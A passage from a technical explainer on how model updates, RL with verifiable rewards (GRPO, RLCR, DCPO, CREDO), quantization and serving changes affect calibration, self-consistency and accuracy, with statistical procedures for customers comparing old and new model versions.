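OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) contains the best-known measurement of such a change. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters had an ECE of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the model averaged 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after. The accuracy and calibration figures therefore come from different questions. The report also doesn't isolate the effect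 of preference training, because GPT-4's post-training included other training too.

Post-training can also make answers more repeatable. In the study by Pinhanez and colleagues, Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B was much more self-consistent than the base model at a low temperature, but only a little more accurate.

### Rewards for right answers only

Many newer models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks each answer to a mathematics or programming problem and gives it a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

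In a common version of this training, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model attempts each problem several times, often eight. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If six of eight attempts are right, each right one scores +0.58 and each wrong one scores −1.73.

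This calculation doesn't use the model's confidence, so a wrong answer gets −1.73 whether the model stated 51% or 99% confidence. If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The training therefore can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

This reward also favours the overconfidence that pretraining discourages. On the 100 questions above, a model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is right 58% of the time on average, while a model that always answers A is right 70% of the time and so earns more reward.

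Ma, Wen and colleagues measured how GRPO training on mathematics problems affected Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. Positive calibration error, which counts only overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on average over five mathematics benchmarks when confidence was measured by token probability.

Other figures from the same experiment complicate this result. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Under the researchers' formula, positive calibration error can't be larger than ECE because it adds up only some of the same gaps, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or use a different calculation. When the researchers asked the model to state its confidence, both calibration measures improved. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, fell from 0.80 to 0.75 for token probability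 and from 0.61 to 0.53, little better than chance, for stated confidence.

Three other groups have trained Qwen3-8B with the same kind of reward: Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*; Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*; and Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*. The table compares the model before and after training, using stated confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, so the last column adds the two to estimate its average stated confidence.

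| Study and test questions | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma, Wen and colleagues, mathematics | 46.4% to 57.4% | 0.435 to 0.372 | 90% to 95% |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 59.3% to 64.2% | 0.344 to 0.315 | 94% to 96% |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 43.9% to 70.6% | 0.472 to 0.199 | 91% to 91% |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics | 55.6% to 66.6% | 0.42 to 0.32 | 98% to 99% |
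| Wang and colleagues, other subjects | 45.4% to 43.9% | 0.469 to 0.515 | 92% to 95% |
| Lee and Lee, other subjects | 51.4% to 47.2% | 0.34 to 0.48 | 85% to 95% |

In all four studies, ECE fell on mathematics, the subject of the training, because accuracy rose toward stated confidence, which was already about 90% or higher. On other subjects, accuracy fell slightly while confidence rose, so the model became more overconfident. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on these subjects fell by 1.5 points and ECE rose by 4.6 points. If a provider trained a new version on more mathematics, the model could therefore become more overconfident while its score on a general benchmark stayed almost the same.

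Self-consistency probably rises during this training. A model that concentrates its probability on fewer responses gives the same answer more often, whether or not that answer is right. If a question has two possible answers and the probability of the more likely one rises from 70% to 98%, the chance that two runs agree rises from 58% to 96%. The evidence from Ma, Wen and colleagues is indirect because their confidence figures come from token probabilities instead of repeated answers.

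### Whether the reward forces a model onto one response

Ma, Wen and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows mathematically from the reward. For a single problem, the expected reward is the sum of the probabilities of all the right responses. They claim that a model can maximise this sum only by giving all the probability to one right response.

Their proof doesn't establish this. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, one by algebra and one by geometry. A model that uses each half the time always gets the full reward, and so does a model that only uses algebra. They acknowledge in the appendix that any spread of probability over correct responses earns the same reward. They then restrict the conclusion to extreme solutions, in which a single response has all the probability, without showing that training leads there.

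Even a complete collapse wouldn't by itself make the model overconfident, because the remaining response is right. Overconfidence arises on new questions. Ma, Wen and colleagues point out that a model's probabilities change gradually between similar questions, while the right answer can change abruptly. A model that has learned to be nearly certain on one question may therefore be just as certain on a similar one where it is wrong. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

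The way training proceeds could explain much of the narrowing. In a simplified analysis by Wang and colleagues, each training step changes the raw score behind an option's probability in proportion to:

probability of the option × (its reward − average reward)

The formula for confidence values also applies to whole responses. Suppose the algebra solution has a probability of 60%, the geometry solution 20% and a wrong response 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so the algebra solution's score rises by 0.12 units and the geometry solution's by 0.04. This makes the algebra solution even more likely relative to the geometry solution, although both are right.

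Once the wrong response has disappeared, the average reward is 1 and the formula makes no further change, so this effect stops while more than one response remains. Chance can narrow the responses further. If a group of eight attempts happens to contain several algebra solutions and no geometry, training reinforces only algebra. A penalty for moving away from the original model would slow this narrowing, but Ma, Wen and colleagues set that penalty to zero.

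The reward favours a single answer when the model can't tell questions apart. In the example with 100 questions, always answering A earns more than any mixture of A and B. This explains overconfidence better than the proof does, because it covers cases where a model is uncertain and some of its answers will be wrong.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma, Wen and colleagues also argue that training an overconfident model for accuracy pushes it in the opposite direction from training it for calibration. They assume the model tends to be more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes right responses more frequent, which raises average confidence, but calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering its confidence.

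The proof treats accuracy as fixed, although accuracy rises in the same step. Suppose a model is right half the time, with an average confidence of 95% in right responses and 85% in wrong ones. Its overall confidence is 90%, which is 40 points too high. If training makes it right 60% of the time without changing its average confidence in either kind of response, its overall confidence rises to 91%, but this is only 31 points too high, so calibration has improved.

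The same correction works in general if calibration error is the squared difference between average confidence c and accuracy a. Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence in that response. The proof measures whether the two goals conflict by multiplying their gradients, the directions in which each would move the model. A negative product means that they conflict. If accuracy is free to change, the product is:

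2(c − a) × (variance of R − covariance of R and φ)

The proof gets a negative product because it leaves out the variance. But for confidence between 0 and 1, the covariance can equal the variance only if the model gives 100% confidence to every right response and 0% to every wrong one, and such a model isn't overconfident. The product is therefore positive for any model that meets the proof's assumptions, and a small step toward higher accuracy also reduces the gap in average confidence.

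### Training for both at once

A conflict can still arise from the way a developer combines the two goals. RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the reward for correctness. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is:

y − (q − y)²

A right answer at 95% confidence receives a reward of 0.9975, a wrong one at 95% receives −0.9025, and a wrong one at 10% receives −0.01. A right answer never receives less than a wrong one. But GRPO applies a single score to the whole response, including the reasoning. If all eight attempts are wrong, the one with the lowest confidence has the highest reward, so the model learns to repeat that attempt's faulty reasoning along with its low confidence.

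Ma, Wen and colleagues designed DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization) to avoid this. DCPO rewards the model's working only if the answer is right, and rewards its stated confidence separately. The confidence reward increases as the confidence gets closer to a target halfway between the attempt's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong) and the group's success rate. If six of eight attempts are right, the target is 87.5% for a right attempt and 37.5% for a wrong one.

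In a controlled comparison, training Qwen3-8B with DCPO or GRPO gave nearly the same accuracy but different calibration. Averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 60.8% with DCPO and 60.4% with GRPO. ECE was 0.128 for DCPO, using stated confidence, and 0.248 for GRPO, using token probability. When the GRPO version was asked to state its confidence, its ECE was 0.372 and its accuracy fell to 57.4%. The resulting accuracy gap of about 3 points between the two versions can explain only a small part of their 24-point gap in ECE.

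Some other models had exactly the same accuracy after both kinds of training. On problems from the 2023 AMC, an American mathematics competition, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 13.3% both times, but its ECE was 0.593 after GRPO and 0.297 after DCPO. Qwen3-14B scored 38.3% on a harder set both times, with an ECE of 0.310 after GRPO and 0.230 after DCPO. Each set contains only a few dozen problems, so the ties in accuracy are partly luck, but the five-benchmark average shows the same pattern.

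DCPO's confidence reward can reward overconfidence because it uses the absolute distance from the target. Suppose a model gets six of eight attempts right but can't distinguish them from the two wrong ones, so it has to state the same confidence for all eight. It earns the most reward by stating 87.5%, the target for the six right attempts, although only 75% of its attempts are right. With squared distance, it would earn the most by stating 75%.

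The other groups' results for Qwen3-8B suggest that improving calibration costs little accuracy. Each cell gives accuracy on mathematics, followed by ECE for stated confidence:

| Study | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma, Wen and colleagues | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Wang and colleagues | 64.2%, 0.315 | 65.3%, 0.145 | 64.7%, 0.122 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |
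| Lee and Lee | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | Not tested |

RLCR had a lower ECE than correctness-only training in all four studies, while its accuracy ranged from 2.4 points lower to 1.1 points higher. The loss of accuracy can be larger for other models. Lee and Lee also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose accuracy was 59.5% with correctness-only rewards and 52.1% with RLCR. Their own method, which also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning, reached 56.7%.

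The evidence for DCPO is less consistent. Wang and colleagues confirmed its large advantage in calibration, but Fan and colleagues found that it was no better calibrated than ordinary GRPO on mathematics over three training runs. Fan's group prompted the models to list possible faults in a solution before stating a confidence, which may have helped the GRPO version.

Fan and colleagues think these methods share a problem: the model has to write its confidence as text and ends up using only a few values. On programming problems, the DCPO version gave about half its answers the same top value. Their alternative, CREDO, adds two tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. If the model gives the high token a probability of 60% and the low token 20%, its confidence is 60/(60 + 20), or 75%. This figure can vary smoothly, so the training software can adjust the model's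 weights directly to bring the figure closer to the target.

CREDO also gives extra weight to attempts whose result differs most from the model's confidence. In one training run, it reached 75.3% accuracy on mathematics with an ECE of 0.094, compared with 71.7% and 0.174 for GRPO. Without the extra weighting, its accuracy was 72.1%, so most of the accuracy gain came from the weighting.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to how models state confidence before reinforcement learning starts. Three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model writes, and by the formula above, a value it rarely writes gains probability very slowly. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

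Their remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra training stage before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each problem, replace the stated confidence in each with a target like DCPO's, and select equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns to state confidence from all the examples but learns to solve problems only from the correct ones.

Adding this stage to DCPO barely changed accuracy on mathematics (64.7% to 64.8%) but lowered ECE from 0.122 to 0.104. On other subjects, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 44.8% and ECE fell from 0.324 to 0.173. A developer who tested only accuracy would probably not notice whether a new version had gone through this stage.

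### Why compression can change answers but not the score

Providers often compress models to run them more cheaply. The most common method is quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, such as 4 or 8 instead of 16. Other methods remove some of the numbers or entire layers.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested six quantization schemes on chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Across seven benchmarks, overall accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped, either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Negative flips are therefore only part of this figure. On multiple-choice tests, including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the number of flips by 20% to 40%.

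Gains and losses nearly cancel out because quantization changes wrong answers more often than right ones. With four options, any change to a right answer is a loss, while a wrong answer must change to the single right one to count as a gain. Quantization adds small errors to the options' probabilities. These errors are most likely to change an answer when the margin between the top two options is narrow, and right answers tend to have wider margins. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the average margin was 76 percentage points for right answers and 43 for wrong ones. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

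Suppose the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. At those rates, 30 right answers would become wrong and 53 wrong answers would change to another option. If a third of those 53 became right, as expected from a random choice among the other three options, the model would gain 18 right answers and its accuracy would fall by 1.2 points. Dutta and colleagues explain that the share is typically higher than a third because the remaining options aren't equally likely. Gains and losses would cancel if that share were 57%. The balance is therefore approximate, and a benchmark with different margins could show a clear loss.

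More answers flipped on harder tasks. With one 4-bit scheme, 8% to 16% of answers flipped on MMLU, compared with 3% to 6% on an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step math word problems, 12% to 30% of answers flipped under two schemes. Models with many flips also did significantly worse in two-turn conversations, as judged by GPT-4.

Later work suggests that this cancellation is common. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons of compressed and original models, with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The typical share of questions whose result changed was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical accuracy, the two models got different questions right. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the published comparisons may not represent compression in general.

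Singh also compared two 4-bit compression methods on Qwen2.5-7B. They scored 74.3% and 73.7% on 1,000 GSM8K problems, but one was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of the problems. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to compress the model. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, drawing a different sample reversed which method scored higher.

Flips are differences between versions, while self-consistency is a property of one version. If the original model always answers B and the compressed copy always answers C, both are perfectly self-consistent. When answers vary, an update can cause a flip with almost no change in consistency, or the reverse:

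- If the probability of B falls from 51% to 49% and C becomes the likeliest answer, the answer at temperature zero flips. But two sampled answers still agree about half the time.
- If the probability of B falls from 90% to 60%, the answer at temperature zero stays the same. But the chance that two sampled answers agree falls from 82% to 52%.

When a model's two likeliest answers to a question have nearly equal probabilities, small errors can easily change which one ranks first, and sampling often picks the less likely one.

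Compression also changes token confidence. Dutta and colleagues measured how far each compressed model's probabilities had moved from the original's, and found that this distance correlated with the number of flips (rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU). But the measure only compares the two models' probabilities, so it can't show whether calibration improved or got worse.

### Serving changes under the same name

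A provider can alter a model's self-consistency without changing its weights. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers with probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1. If the provider lowers the default temperature to 0.5, the probabilities become 84% and 16%, and the chance that two sampled answers match rises from 58% to 74%.

Some services also discard unlikely words before sampling. A common rule keeps the most likely words until their combined probability reaches a set limit. With a limit of 80%, a word with a probability of 85% would be the only one left, so the model would pick it every time. Neither setting changes which word is most likely, so a benchmark run at temperature zero would give the same result before and after a change to either one.

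Faults in the serving software can have less predictable effects. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sometimes excluded the most likely token when the model was choosing the next one. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's evaluations didn't pick up the problems that users were reporting, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

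When requests to one model name go to servers with different configurations, customers can experience flips between versions as inconsistency. Suppose a provider runs the original model on half its servers and a compressed copy on the other half. On a question where the original always answers B and the copy always answers C, two identical requests get different answers half the time. The customer sees one inconsistent model, even though each copy is self-consistent. If the two copies are equally accurate, the benchmark score stays the same.

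## Testing a new version against the old one

Customers can measure a change in a model's behaviour by running both versions before the provider retires the old one, though they usually can't tell which of these causes produced it.

### A procedure for customers

1. Keep using the old snapshot, under its exact name, until the comparison is finished. Save the prompt and settings along with it.
2. Choose the test questions, and decide how large a loss of accuracy, self-consistency and calibration would be acceptable.
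3. Send every question to both versions K times, during the same days and with the same settings.
4. For each run, store the full reply, the extracted answer, whether it was right, and the model's confidence.
5. Calculate the difference between the versions on each measure, with a range of uncertainty.
6. Repeat the calculation for important groups of questions.
7. Choose new confidence thresholds for any software that acts on the model's confidence.

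Running 500 questions ten times on each version takes 10,000 requests. Storing the full replies lets a developer fix a faulty extraction program or answer key even after the old version is no longer available.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of questions, so that developers can compare results over time, and on a new set that reflects what users are asking now.

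Running both versions on the same days reduces the risk that a change in the provider's other software distorts the comparison. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual check of Claude models in which a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure was the cause, but ordinary sampling could also explain a single failure. Ten runs on each day would have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

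It also helps to run the old version more than once, because some results change between runs even without an update. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), the same model answered 280 science questions three times. Between any two runs, an average of 7.4% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A developer who ran this model once before and once after an update that changed nothing would therefore see about 7% of the results flip. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compares version changes with repeat runs for models that grade other models' work. Changing versions flipped 12 percentage points more verdicts than rerunning a single version did for the Qwen judges, and 35 points more for the Gemma judges.

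The measured effect of an update can depend heavily on the grading rules. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) reports that an update to a commercial model lowered its score on an instruction-following test by 3.9 points under strict grading, but by only 0.04 points under looser grading. A developer whose software needs an exact format should use the strict score, while the loose score may matter more to one whose users read the replies directly.

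### How large a difference chance can produce

Suppose both versions have a 50% chance of getting a question right, and each answers it ten times. The standard error is about 0.16 for each version's share of right answers and about 0.22 for the difference between the two shares. One version could easily get seven right and the other four, even though both have the same chance of being right. An 80% chance of detecting a real change from 40% to 60% on a single question would require nearly 100 runs per version.

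Averaging over 500 such questions reduces the standard error of the average difference to 0.01, or one percentage point. A developer could then detect a change of three points, even though hardly any single question would show it.

This calculation covers only the variation between runs, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since a different set might have favoured the other version. More runs reduce only prediction noise. Suppose an update shifts the chance of a right answer by different amounts on different questions, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and most chances are near 50%. With 500 questions, the margin of error for the average change is:

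- 6.4 points with one run per version
- 2.6 points with ten runs
- 1.9 points with a hundred runs

Doubling the number of questions to 1,000 and keeping ten runs also gives 1.9 points, with a fifth as many answers as a hundred runs on 500 questions.

Using the same questions for both versions makes the comparison more precise, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for the standard error of such a paired comparison:

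standard error = √(variance of the differences on each question / number of questions)

Suppose two versions each get 800 of 1,000 questions right in a single run, and on 100 questions one version is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is 1.0 percentage point if the results are paired by question, but 1.8 points if the two scores are treated as coming from unrelated sets of questions.

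This formula works for accuracy, pairwise agreement and the Brier score because they are averages over questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) has no value for a single question, so the developer needs the bootstrap instead. A program draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference in ECE between the versions on that set. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results give the range of uncertainty.

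The program has to draw whole questions, each with all its runs from both versions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, follows this rule because repeated answers to one question are not independent. If a model gets the same 80 of 100 questions right on all ten runs, the standard error of its accuracy is 4 percentage points. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would understate it as 1.3 points.

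The same problem arises when several questions concern one document, and the program should then draw whole documents. But *Scientific Agents* warns that drawing whole groups, such as documents, is unstable with fewer than eight groups. The alternative is to draw questions within each group, but the result then applies only to those groups.

### Setting a tolerance

Developers should decide before the test how much change they will accept, based on how the product is used. A company whose customers compare answers with each other may accept only a small loss of self-consistency, while one that uses the model's confidence to choose which answers staff check may care more about calibration.

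A range of uncertainty that includes zero doesn't show that nothing changed, because a small enough test would nearly always produce one. A better rule is to accept the new version on a measure only if the whole range lies within the tolerance. These invented figures show three possible outcomes:

| Measure | Change | 95% range | Largest acceptable loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.3 points | −1.6 to +1.0 | 2 points | Acceptable |
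| Pairwise agreement | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.06 | 0.03 | Too large a loss |
| ECE | +0.03 | +0.01 to +0.05 | 0.03 | More questions needed |

A developer who looked only at the first row would approve this update.

Developers who choose the tolerance after seeing the results can easily pick one that the new version happens to meet. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* acknowledges that its thresholds were conventional and were formalized only after some of the data existed, so it presents them as a proposal.

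### Slices, prompts and randomness

After finding frequent negative flips in GPT-3.5 models, Ma and colleagues proposed that developers change how they test updates by testing slices of the data, tracking versions of the prompt as well as the model, and allowing for randomness in the answers. The ranges of uncertainty above are one way to allow for that randomness.

Ma and colleagues argue that testing every question separately would be unworkable because so many individual answers flip, while a single overall score is too coarse to show developers what went wrong. They suggest testing slices, which are groups of similar cases such as complaints about refunds, and failing a test only if the slice's score changes by more than a set amount. In their GitHub data, discussions where the toxicity was aimed at code made up 21.6% of the toxic discussions but 33.3% of the negative flips among them.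 That slice contained only about 16 discussions, so a single flip would change its accuracy by 6 points. Developers therefore need to collect extra questions for the slices they care about.

*Test Before You Deploy* found a similar pattern in programming tasks. Database and login functions stayed mostly stable between Claude versions, but output changed more on tasks that required structured data. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt specified Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in unrequested information.

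Testing many slices increases the risk of false alarms. If nothing has changed and a developer tests 20 independent slices, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *evalci* corrects for this with Holm's method. With 20 slices, the smallest p-value must be below 5%/20, the next below 5%/19, and so on until one is above its limit. The library applies the correction to every comparison, so developers can't avoid it by reporting only the striking ones.

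Developers need to track prompts because the best prompt for one version may not be the best for the next. On Civil Comments, Ma and colleagues' detailed instruction gave the highest accuracy for the first four models. With the fifth, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, it scored 8.7 points lower than the prompt with examples. A developer should first run the new version with the old prompt to see the effect of changing only the model. If the result is poor, the developer should then adapt the prompt and test it on questions that weren't used to adapt it.

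The comparison for each slice and prompt should include self-consistency and calibration as well as accuracy.

### Refitting confidence thresholds

Suppose a company sends answers straight to customers when the model's confidence is at least 90%, and passes the rest to staff. With the old version from the earlier calibration example, the company would send 600 answers straight to customers, and 30 of them would be wrong. With the equally accurate new version, it would send 900, and 160 of them would be wrong.

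To refit the threshold, the company finds the lowest confidence at which the new version's answers are right often enough. This works well if the update only shifted the stated confidence levels. If a new version stated 99% for the 600 answers that used to get 95%, and 92% for the other 400, the company could raise the threshold to 95% and get the same result as before.

Refitting can't restore lost discrimination. In that example, even the new version's most confident answers are right only 82.2% of the time, so no threshold would select answers that are right 95% of the time. The company would have to accept more mistakes, pass more answers to staff, or try a different signal, such as agreement among repeated answers.

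*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* makes a similar distinction in its test for new judges. A new judge's scores need recalibrating if it ranks work sensibly but uses the scale differently, whereas recalibration is the wrong remedy if its judgement has got worse. According to the paper, a single number for how much the judge has changed would mix up the two problems. The paper uses isotonic regression to recalibrate scores, which fits a curve that never falls. Applied to stated confidence, this method would turn each figure into an estimate of how often answers given with that confidence are right.

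The company should choose the threshold on half of the questions and check it on the other half, because a threshold usually looks best on the data used to choose it. Even then, if 300 answers in the second half are above the threshold and 95% of them are right, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points.

After refitting, the company can measure how often the new version would handle a request differently from the old one. *RADE* defines this as the probability that, for the same request, two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the request to a person. It can reveal that an update has changed how many requests reach staff. But it can't detect a change from one answer to another, so the developer still needs the other tests.

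### Finding the individual questions that changed

Clinical psychologists use the Reliable Change Index to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the test's measurement error. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, adapted it to benchmark questions. He tested two pairs of small open models, Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and 3. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, which have up to ten options each, ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

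The index divides the change in a question's share of right answers by an estimate of the noise:

index = (new share right − old share right) / standard error of the difference

Cacioli estimated the noise from how well random halves of the ten runs agreed across the whole benchmark. For Llama, the standard error was 0.085. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so Llama's share of right answers had to change by more than 0.167.

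Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 points for Qwen, but performance changed reliably on 21% and 28% of the questions, respectively. Qwen improved on 306 questions and got worse on 254. Llama 3.1 got worse on more physics questions than it improved on, and Qwen 3 did the same in law.

However, the limit of 0.167 is too low for questions of medium difficulty. Scores move in steps of 0.1, so a change of two answers in ten exceeds it. If both versions have the same 50% chance of being right, two sets of ten runs will differ by two or more answers about half the time. At 90%, they will differ by that much about a quarter of the time. All of these differences would count as reliable changes under the index.

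The limit is low because Cacioli used one noise estimate for every question. Llama 3 was always wrong on 906 questions and always right on 524, and because these questions showed no variation across runs, they lowered the estimate. He calls the method conservative because separate estimates by difficulty classified even more changes as reliable. But the method can't be conservative for questions that the model answers correctly about 50% of the time, where the noise follows from the number of runs.

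The Llama counts also disagree. The percentages for the whole benchmark imply that 426 questions changed. After Cacioli excluded 1,048 questions that were always right or always wrong in both versions, the percentages imply that 591 of the remaining 952 changed, but excluding questions can't increase the number that changed. He also reports that 56.4% of the 952, or about 537, moved by at least 0.2, which should be the same group. The Qwen counts of reliable changes agree.

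Cacioli tested the counts by randomly swapping the labels of the two versions 1,000 times. Three of the four counts exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts, but the number of Qwen questions that got worse, 254, was below its limit of 299. The test can show whether the changes favour one direction but not whether they exceed the noise, because swapping the labels on a question turns an improvement into a loss of the same size. The shuffled limits are about what coin tosses would give for 426 Llama questions and 560 Qwen questions. For Llama, Cacioli compared the limit of 229 with the larger counts, 321 and 270, but the counts from the set of 426 are 220 and 206, both below the limit.

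Many of the changes were still too large to be noise. Among the questions with a reliable change, the median shift was 0.5 for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen. Even at medium difficulty, chance alone would shift only about 4% of unchanged questions by 0.5 or more. This is good support for Cacioli's main conclusion that a small gain in accuracy can hide many gains and losses, but not for the exact numbers of changed questions.

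Cacioli's best-known figure is that 179 (42%) of the 425 Llama questions the index classed as changed had the same result in single runs of the two versions at temperature zero. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* repeats this figure without qualification. The real share that single runs miss may be lower, because the index wrongly classes some unchanged questions as changed. Cacioli also writes that single runs falsely flagged 25% of unchanged questions, but his figures show that 25% of the questions they flagged were unchanged, which is about 5% of all unchanged questions.

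The index detects changes in accuracy on individual questions, which are different from changes in consistency. If the chance of a right answer rises from 30% to 70%, the index will probably flag the question, although the model's outcome consistency on it hasn't changed. If a model starts giving several different wrong answers instead of one, the index stays at zero. The index doesn't use confidence, so it can't detect a change in calibration.

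But the study does contain evidence about consistency. Cacioli reports intraclass correlation coefficients, and the formula given earlier converts these to outcome consistency:

| | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 38.6% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Intraclass correlation coefficient | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
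| Chance that two runs differ in outcome | 10.3% | 12.6% | 5.2% | 2.1% |

Both updates raised accuracy slightly, but Llama became less consistent and Qwen became more consistent. The comparison tested small, compressed models on one benchmark, and Qwen 3 ran without its reasoning mode. But it used 2,000 questions and ten runs per version, more than most of the other evidence on successive releases.

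### Predicting negative flips

The negative flip rate is the usual measure of how many questions got worse. A negative flip is a question that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Some researchers divide the number of negative flips by the total number of questions, and others by the number the old version got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the second definition. In their test of Llama 3 and 3.1 on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but Llama 3.1 missed 277 of the 951 questions that Llama 3 got right. The negative flip rate is 29.1% by their definition and 9.2% by the other. Accuracy hardly changed because about 259 questions went from wrong to right.

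A negative flip rate based on single runs includes noise. If two runs of an unchanged model differ in outcome on 7.4% of questions, as in *Scientific Agents*, about half of these will look like negative flips. The rate also doesn't measure calibration or either version's self-consistency.

Sheng and Lu wanted to predict which answers would flip, so that a company could send those requests to a person or back to the old version. They tested five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks, running each version once at temperature zero. One possible signal was the new version's confidence, measured by token probability. Others compared the two versions, for example by how much more probability the new version assigned to its own answer than the old version did.

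Confidence was the best predictor of flips on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. Comparing the old and new versions added useful information more often on harder mathematics and programming, where a fluent and confident answer can still contain a mistake. In one update of Google's Gemma, confidence was worse than chance at predicting flips on a programming test (AUROC of 0.42), although that test included only 17 flips.

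The old version's confidence was a less reliable guide to which answers would flip. Low confidence before the update predicted flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.84, but less well on the same programming test, where the AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.64. This weaker relationship is consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that many of the answers that flipped were ones the old model had given every time.

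On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence predicted negative flips with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 among questions that the old version got right. Among those questions, every wrong answer by the new version is a negative flip, so the AUROC measures how well the new version's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This result looks better than it would be in practice, because a company serving customers doesn't know which questions the old version would get right. On the full set of questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, because the new version is also unsure about many questions that both versions get wrong.

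Sheng and Lu then simulated a fallback that sends the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. They tested it in three cases, using a signal that compares the versions:

| Update and test | Flips caught by comparing versions | Flips caught by low confidence | Change in accuracy when comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, mathematics | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
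| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Returning to the old model also loses some answers that only the new one gets right, so accuracy clearly improved in just one case. The test in that case has 164 problems, so the gain of 1.8 points is about three more problems solved. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, and acknowledge that a real system would need separate data to choose them.

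The fallback would be difficult for most API customers to use. The provider has to keep the old model available, and both models have to run on each request so their outputs can be compared. Some of the signals also require access to the models' internal calculations. The method doesn't measure self-consistency, and its confidence test measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not whether the confidence figures match accuracy. A fallback could also make a product less consistent if repeats of the same request go to different versions.

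### Training a new version to preserve old answers

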